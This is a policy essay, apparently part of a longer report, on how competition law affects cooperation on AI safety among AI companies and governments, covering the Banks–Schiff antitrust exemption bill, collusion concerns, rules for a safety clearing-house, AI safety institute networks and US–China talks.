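Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield published the first full analysis of this problem in *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021), which focuses on European law. They examined forms of cooperation that researchers had proposed for AI companies, from sharing very large profits to helping a rival with safety, and suggested ways to reduce the legal risks.

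In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI and to help it instead. The help could benefit customers by improving the rival's product, but if OpenAI stopped competing, customers would lose one of the few companies able to offer an alternative. A company could reduce its legal risk under competition law by helping the rival while continuing to compete.

The table applies these general principles to exchanges that a clearing-house might handle. The actual risk would depend on the details.

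| What rivals do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety method | Low | Everyone can use it, including customers and new competitors |
| Warn each other about a jailbreak or an attacker | Low | It reveals little about prices or plans |
| Test each other's released models | Low | Each still decides alone what to sell |
| Share test results for unreleased models | Medium | The results may reveal a release date |
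| Agree on a minimum set of safety tests | Medium | Small companies may be unable to afford the tests |
| Refuse to deal with a developer that fails the tests | High | It can force a competitor out |
| Agree on a date before which nobody releases | High | It limits what customers can buy |
| Exchange future prices | Very high | It makes collusion easy |

Most of what the Frontier Model Forum exchanges belongs near the top of the table. Most of the work of a clearing-house for safety methods would also belong there, because sharing a method usually improves more companies' products. Competition law is a much greater obstacle to agreements on release dates.

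The kind of sharing that companies most resist may raise the fewest problems under competition law. In the earlier example, company A found a lie detector that also cut the cost of training by 10%. Giving rivals the cheaper training technique would usually strengthen competition, but A would keep it secret for commercial reasons, which no change in antitrust law would remove.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

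On 23 July 2026, the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or help each other deal with certain AI risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks.

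The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- a hostile state, or a company it controls, steals, distils or builds AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI substantially helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure
- people lose much of their ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI improves itself in a way that makes one of the dangers above substantially more likely
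- someone gains unauthorised access to an AI system in a way that creates one of these dangers or benefits a hostile state

A company would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing these risks, though an insubstantial part of its action could serve another purpose. If sued, the company would have to prove that it met these conditions. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

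For agreements to delay, the companies would also first have to send the Department of Justice a written notice describing the risk and the proposed limit. The notice would not be public. The department could ask a court to stop the agreement if it was likely to increase AI risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith.

The bill states that its exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost data. That sentence does not mention the exemption for agreed delays. Those agreements must still have safety as their exclusive purpose, but a court would have to decide what that requirement excludes.

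A's lie detector would probably qualify, because a model that deceives its testers is harder to control. The training technique probably would not, because it also has a substantial separate purpose, which is to save money. The bill also leaves out many ordinary safety problems. A method that stopped a chatbot from giving wrong medical advice or discriminating against job applicants would fit none of the six categories, so only existing law would protect developers that shared it.

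The sponsors presented the bill as a way to stay ahead of China. In announcing it, Sen. Jim Banks called AI a race "that America can't afford to lose" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Yet the bill would also let American companies agree to slow down. A company could argue that delaying a dangerous model would serve both aims by keeping it away from Chinese distillers for longer.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) described the Banks–Schiff proposal as part of that bill, but gave any AI proposal a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

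### The case that existing law is enough

The companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one before starting work, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later told reporters the same.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks the law leaves companies more room to coordinate on AI safety than the debate suggests. He points to several existing routes that offer different amounts of protection and oversight. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask it to state in a "business review letter" whether it would object.

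For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down for safety. Most of the experts it quotes anonymously opposed an exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance from the government. One argued that new technology might soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas an agency can amend or withdraw its guidance more easily.

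Critics of the existing legal routes for sharing safety findings argue that they are too slow and protect too little. Business review letters often take months, according to Just Security, and a company may need to warn a rival within days. In late 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and has not replaced them. New guidance would bind only the agencies that issued it, so customers could still sue, as the subscribers did six days after Amodei's essay, and so could state governments.

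That lawsuit is better evidence of the risk of agreeing to slow down than of the risk of sharing information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged warnings since 2025 without an exemption. But Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

### The case for a safe harbour

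A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Supporters want one because even a small legal risk can stop researchers from contacting their counterparts at other companies. An article in Lawfare argues that the possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies even from lawful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, similarly argues for adapting antitrust policy without abandoning its main principles.

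Suppose a company would gain $1 million by exchanging a finding with rivals, and the public would gain $50 million. The company's lawyers estimate a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $200 million, an expected loss of $4 million, so the company refuses. If a safe harbour cut the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss would fall to $0.4 million and the company would go ahead with the exchange.

Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In April 2014, American antitrust agencies said they did not see antitrust law as a barrier to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies were still uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption. The Banks–Schiff bill borrows much of the exemption's language. A Just Security article concedes that the 2015 law may not have greatly changed what companies could legally do, but argues that it made the limits far clearer. The writers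 are not neutral, since their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the Banks–Schiff bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

A safe harbour helps only if the law is what stops companies from sharing. In the earlier example of a clearing-house with five members, a contributor gained 4 if helping rivals did not hurt its business. If legal risk reduced that result by 5, the contributor would lose 1. A safe harbour that removed 4 of those 5 would make contributing worthwhile again, with a gain of 3. But if the contributor also lost 1.5 in business for each of the four rivals it helped, it would lose 2 even without any legal risk, so a safe harbour would not change its decision.

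Legal caution and commercial interest both limit what companies share. Employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers prevent more cooperation. The Forum's silence on countering distillation fits this, since distillation hurts all its members and they have little commercial reason not to discuss it. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report seem to be commercial, because the removed evidence would be just as useful to competitors under a safe harbour. Companies may also prefer to blame the law when they withhold information partly for commercial reasons.

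The bill would not give companies complete certainty either. It offers a defence that a company must prove in court, so a lawsuit could still be long and expensive.

### The charge of collusion

Critics suspect that the largest AI companies want an antitrust exemption for their own benefit. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

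This suspicion has some historical support. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share patents on devices that reduced pollution, an arrangement that looked much like a clearing-house for a public good. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused them of using this cooperation to delay the devices, since none of them had to fear that a rival would install a better one first. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt and accepted an order not to restrain competition in this way.

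AI companies could misuse a clearing-house in the same way. Suppose each of four developers would normally spend 10 units a year on safety research to stay ahead of the others. If every finding goes to everyone immediately, no developer can win customers with a better method, and each might cut its spending to 6, lowering the total from 40 to 24. Sharing would then remove the "race to the top" that Amodei describes. Letting the contributor use a finding for a short time before the others receive it would preserve some of that competition.

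An agreed delay could also protect the leaders' profits. Existing models would remain the best available for longer, and their owners could keep charging for them without paying to develop replacements as quickly. Rules on testing could exclude small developers if the required tests were expensive.

Supporters reply that the bill guards against this, because companies would have to prove their good faith and the government would hear about an agreed delay before it began. A company can also sincerely want both regulation and an exemption. If it fears losing ground by slowing down alone, it could accept either a law that slowed everyone or permission to make an agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that even the subscribers who sued do not object to companies asking the government for rules.

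These safeguards depend on the Department of Justice being able to judge a claim about AI safety. The companies would know far more than the department about how dangerous a model was and how long the tests would take. An outside evaluator could check whether the danger was real and whether a shorter delay would be enough. The agreement could also end automatically on a set date unless new evidence justified extending it.

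The charge of collusion is much weaker against companies that share safety findings than against companies that agree to slow development. If a company gives its rivals a method for catching dangerous errors, customers usually get safer products from all of them. This is a reason to treat the bill's two exemptions separately. Congress could pass the exemption for sharing information and leave decisions about slowing down to public regulation.

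### Keeping a clearing-house lawful

An American exemption would not protect an international clearing-house in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition in the European market, wherever the companies are based. It expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

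An agreement can be exempt from this ban if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves companies competing over a substantial part of the market. An agreement on a shared safety method could meet all four conditions, but an agreement to delay every frontier model would have particular trouble meeting the last.

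A European case about car exhausts illustrates what kinds of cooperation competition law allows and forbids. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission had no concerns about the carmakers standardising the opening for adding the cleaning fluid, discussing the fluid's quality, or jointly developing software to control the dose.

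AI developers could share a file format for safety tests, common quality standards and a testing tool, but they should not agree to do no more than the standards require. Agreeing on a minimum set of tests is legally safer than agreeing on a release date, because a company that works faster can still release its model as soon as it passes. But a test that always takes three months has much the same effect as a three-month delay, so the companies would need to show that the danger justified it.

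A clearing-house that wanted to stay lawful on both sides of the Atlantic could adopt the following rules, each of which has a price.

| Rule | Why it reduces legal risk | What the clearing-house loses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff remove prices, costs, customers' names and release dates from submissions | Rivals cannot use them to adjust their own plans | Members may not know how soon a danger will reach the public |
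| Each member decides alone what to release and when | There is no agreement to limit output | It cannot solve the release-date dilemma directly |
| Any developer that meets published, relevant criteria can join | Large companies cannot use membership to shut out small ones | More members hold copies that thieves could steal |
| Members may always do more than the common standard | They can still compete on safety | Contributors may keep their best methods for themselves |
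| Members use findings only for safety | The exchange has a clear and limited purpose | Somebody has to check how members use them |

The clearing-house's staff need to follow the first rule too. If they told B what A had confided about its next product, the clearing-house would become a channel for collusion even if A and B never spoke. Staff who handle raw submissions should therefore not work for a member, and a competition lawyer should attend meetings where members discuss unreleased models.

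The rule on membership conflicts with admitting only companies that contribute findings, because a small developer may have none that the leaders want. The clearing-house could let such a developer pay a fee or help test other members' findings instead. It could still refuse a company that failed a security check, provided it applied the same check to everyone.

Before opening, the clearing-house could ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter and the European Commission for informal guidance. Getting these would take time, but the agencies could approve general rules in advance so that members would not have to seek advice about each urgent warning. Their approval would not prevent every private lawsuit.

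Competition law would not require the clearing-house to exclude Chinese developers. American members might even break the law if they excluded them only to protect market share. But concerns about theft, export controls and national security could still keep Chinese developers out, and companies cannot resolve those concerns without governments.

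## What governments share with one another about AI safety

An international clearing-house would need governments to allow it, and some governments already share information about AI safety with one another. Their main channel is a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI and research its risks. The United States and Britain belong to the network, but China does not.

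### The network of AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up three months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical bodies with no power to regulate. Britain promised its institute about £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and around a dozen staff.

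The network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), they agreed to share research findings, the results of their own tests, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools, but only "as appropriate". Several Chinese organisations had formed their own AI safety network, but Araujo and colleagues found few signs that the Chinese government was involved.

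The members' first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, was modest. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on existing sets of maths problems, reading questions and multilingual general-knowledge questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that their experts met weekly and recorded their settings, such as how random and how long the model's answers could be.

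These settings can greatly change a result. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems, but 15 of its solutions exceed one institute's length limit. That institute will report a score of 65, while another will report 80. If a law or agreement banned the release of models that scored above 70, the two institutes would disagree about whether this model could be released.

A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant. A third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, for fraud, weak cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

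Anyone could download Llama 3.1, so Meta revealed no secrets in the first exercise. In the earlier formula for when contributing is worthwhile, *r* was close to zero.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The American institute, which hosted the meeting, had dropped the word from its own name six months earlier. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

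Members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. In an accompanying article, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold test material on weapons and hacking, along with what they learn about bypassing a model's safeguards.

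The network therefore exchanges mostly research on how to measure AI. Better measurement could reduce the uncertainty about danger that made cooperation collapse in the climate experiments, but it would not give a developer with a weak safety team a new way to fix its model.

### Sorting information by risk

Thurnherr's paper discusses what the British and American institutes should tell the other members. These two matter most because the leading AI companies are in their jurisdictions and give them information that other institutes cannot get. If the two institutes shared it carelessly, the companies might stop cooperating.

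Thurnherr sorts information that seems useful to share into three tiers, based on whether it could contain a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

| Tier | Examples | What the institutes should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Share by default |
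| Grey area | Early research results, detailed testing methods, forecasts of AI capabilities, test results for released models | Decide case by case |
| High trust | Test results for unreleased models, access to those models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Keep out of the network, but perhaps share with a close ally |

A test result can move between tiers when the model is released. Before the release, competitors could learn from the result what is coming, so it belongs in the high-trust tier. Afterwards it falls into the grey area, because customers can already see much of what the model does, but by then other institutes can no longer use the result to prepare.

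It is unclear whether detailed testing methods are safe to share, because testers often have to find a way to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and a criminal who obtained their technique could do the same. Even a forecast carries some risk, since a thief who learns that the next model will be good at designing weapons has more reason to steal it.

Close allies share material that requires a high level of trust. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Britain also agreed to give Canada's institute part of its priority access to a public supercomputing programme for joint research, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*.

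Sharing has a less obvious drawback, which Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture". Suppose three institutes look for a dangerous ability with three different methods, each with a 20% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If the institutes all adopt the same method, they all miss it 20% of the time. An international clearing-house could create the same problem by persuading everyone to use the best available test.

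Thurnherr presents the framework as provisional and marks many of its ratings as unclear. The framework also covers what institutes know, which is much less than companies know. The lie detector in the earlier example, which also made training cheaper, would contain company secrets and advance capabilities, so under these rules an institute that learned how it worked should not tell the network.

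### Research that rivals could share

Thurnherr's tiers are for friendly governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers the harder case of rivals such as the United States and China. It rates four areas of research by how likely cooperation in each is to advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm.

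| Risk of cooperating on | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

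**Verification** means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. This rarely improves the system, and the two sides can agree beforehand on what to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The main dangers are that inspectors in a data centre will learn about its hardware or security, and that one side will build a hidden flaw into a jointly designed tool so that it can fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

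**Protocols** are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They score best because they mostly consist of common knowledge, but governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

**Infrastructure** includes shared computers and research software. A country could use either to build more capable AI, or tamper with either to spy on its partner. With shared computers, though, each side may notice what the other is doing.

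**Evaluations** test what a model can do, and some are risky to share. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires knowledge that governments keep secret. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also be used to improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. Tests for false or biased answers are much less risky to share.

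These ratings are expert judgements about broad areas, and Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate the benefits of cooperating. A protocol may be safe to share because it contains little that the other side lacks. Verification is more valuable than sharing such a protocol, because RAND's model and others suggest that countries will slow down only if they can check that their rivals have too.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, are more optimistic about evaluations. Their report came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They count some evaluations among the "areas of mutual interest", along with verification, risk-management standards and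 thresholds for unacceptable risk. They draw a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information.

Bengio co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent evidence. The aircraft comparison is imperfect because the same regulators certify planes from both manufacturers, whereas no regulator has authority over both American and Chinese AI developers.

Still, the Singapore report is evidence that scientists and companies from rival countries can agree on what to study. American and Chinese scientists already work together to some extent. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have none.

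Bengio and colleagues also write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. This limits what any clearing-house could do.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, as the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic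 Complexities*.

The United States and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026. The first round took place within trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

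The plans were initially to exchange views rather than research, but they have since become more specific. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The risk depends on how detailed those methods are. General good practice is close to a protocol, which Bucknall and colleagues consider safe to share, but a full method for testing a model's knowledge of weapons is not close to one.

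Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced that the meeting had produced a political commitment that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article mentions no exchange of testing methods.

The incident channel could become a small clearing-house for warnings. But two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

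Without an agreed threshold for alerts, silence is hard to interpret. Suppose a country averages four incidents a year that its rival would want to know about, occurring at random times, and reports a quarter of them. Any three-month period would have a 78% chance of passing without an alert. The rival could not tell whether nothing had happened or the country had judged an incident too minor to report. Members of the Biosafety Clearing-House left out many records even though a treaty specified what they had to post.

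### The United Nations, Paris and Manchester

Several wider initiatives were also under way by late 2026. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended an independent scientific panel to publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, and the General Assembly created a panel in 2025. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it only reviews existing research.

On 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Four days earlier, at the summit in Shenzhen, President Trump had opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi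 Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to alert each other to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

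Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister's office said on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach more widely than the Paris Call, but it is still only a proposal.

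| Initiative | Exchange of research | Incident alerts | Political statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Testing methods planned | Agreed | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | Reviews existing research | No | No |
| Guterres's call | No | No | Yes |
| Paris Call | No | Promised | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | No | Disclosure proposed | Proposed |

None of these would transfer a new safety method from one developer to another. The alerts come closest to a clearing-house and resemble the warnings that American companies already exchange through the Frontier Model Forum.

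Governments may be able to share AI safety findings without much further agreement. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the UN, NATO and the African Union, and finds that they pursue similar goals by different means. For example, some want officials to approve the use of AI in a decision, while others want citizens to know about it. Turbov concludes that governments can cooperate without adopting the same rules. A clearing-house could then accept findings from countries with very different laws. But similar wording in policy documents is weak evidence that governments would give each other anything valuable, especially since many of the shared goals concern health, climate and education.

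### Whether rivalry rules out exchange

There is good reason to doubt that the United States and China will share much. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this will refuse to share any finding that might narrow the lead, however much safer it would make Chinese models.

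Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that earlier talks turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Holding AI talks within trade negotiations may make such breakdowns more likely, because a dispute over tariffs could end both.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials could explain the early devices without revealing how their weapons worked. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped them reach arms control agreements.

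The Americans did not need to trust the Soviet Union to benefit from Soviet safeguards against an unauthorised nuclear explosion, which could have started a war. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) similarly credits "mutual interest, not mutual trust" for the survival of its unofficial talks with Chinese experts on AI and national security.

Bucknall and colleagues chose historical cases in which rivals did cooperate, so the cases show that narrow exchange is possible but not how often it happens. Such exchange can also end, as it did when the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

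Few AI safety measures can be separated from the dangerous technology as easily as a lock can be separated from a bomb. A filter that removes weapons-related material from training data may come close. Bengio and colleagues consider careful filtering the hardest safeguard to remove from a model once its developer has published the weights. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and criminals anywhere can use them.

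Suppose that misuse of Chinese models does 10 units of expected harm a year to Americans, and that a better filter would reduce this to 7. Giving Chinese developers the filter would also save them work, which would shrink America's lead by the equivalent of 1 unit. The United States would gain 2 units by sharing it, even if China gave nothing in return. If the filter also made the models more capable and shrank the lead by 5 units instead, sharing it would leave the United States 2 units worse off. Experts would have to check the filter before it was shared, because it might reveal which facts its designers considered most dangerous.

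Rivalry therefore seems to rule out a single repository of frontier safety research open to both countries. They could still share incident alerts, protocols, verification tools and a few safeguards that add little to a model's abilities. Allies can go further, as Britain and the United States did with o1, but even they would need the companies' consent to share most new methods.

The form of a channel between governments may affect how long it lasts. The Geneva dialogue ended when the American government changed, while the network of institutes continued under the new administration with a different name and a narrower focus on measurement. These are only two cases, but a new government may find it easier to keep weekly meetings where technical staff compare test settings than a dialogue between political appointees.
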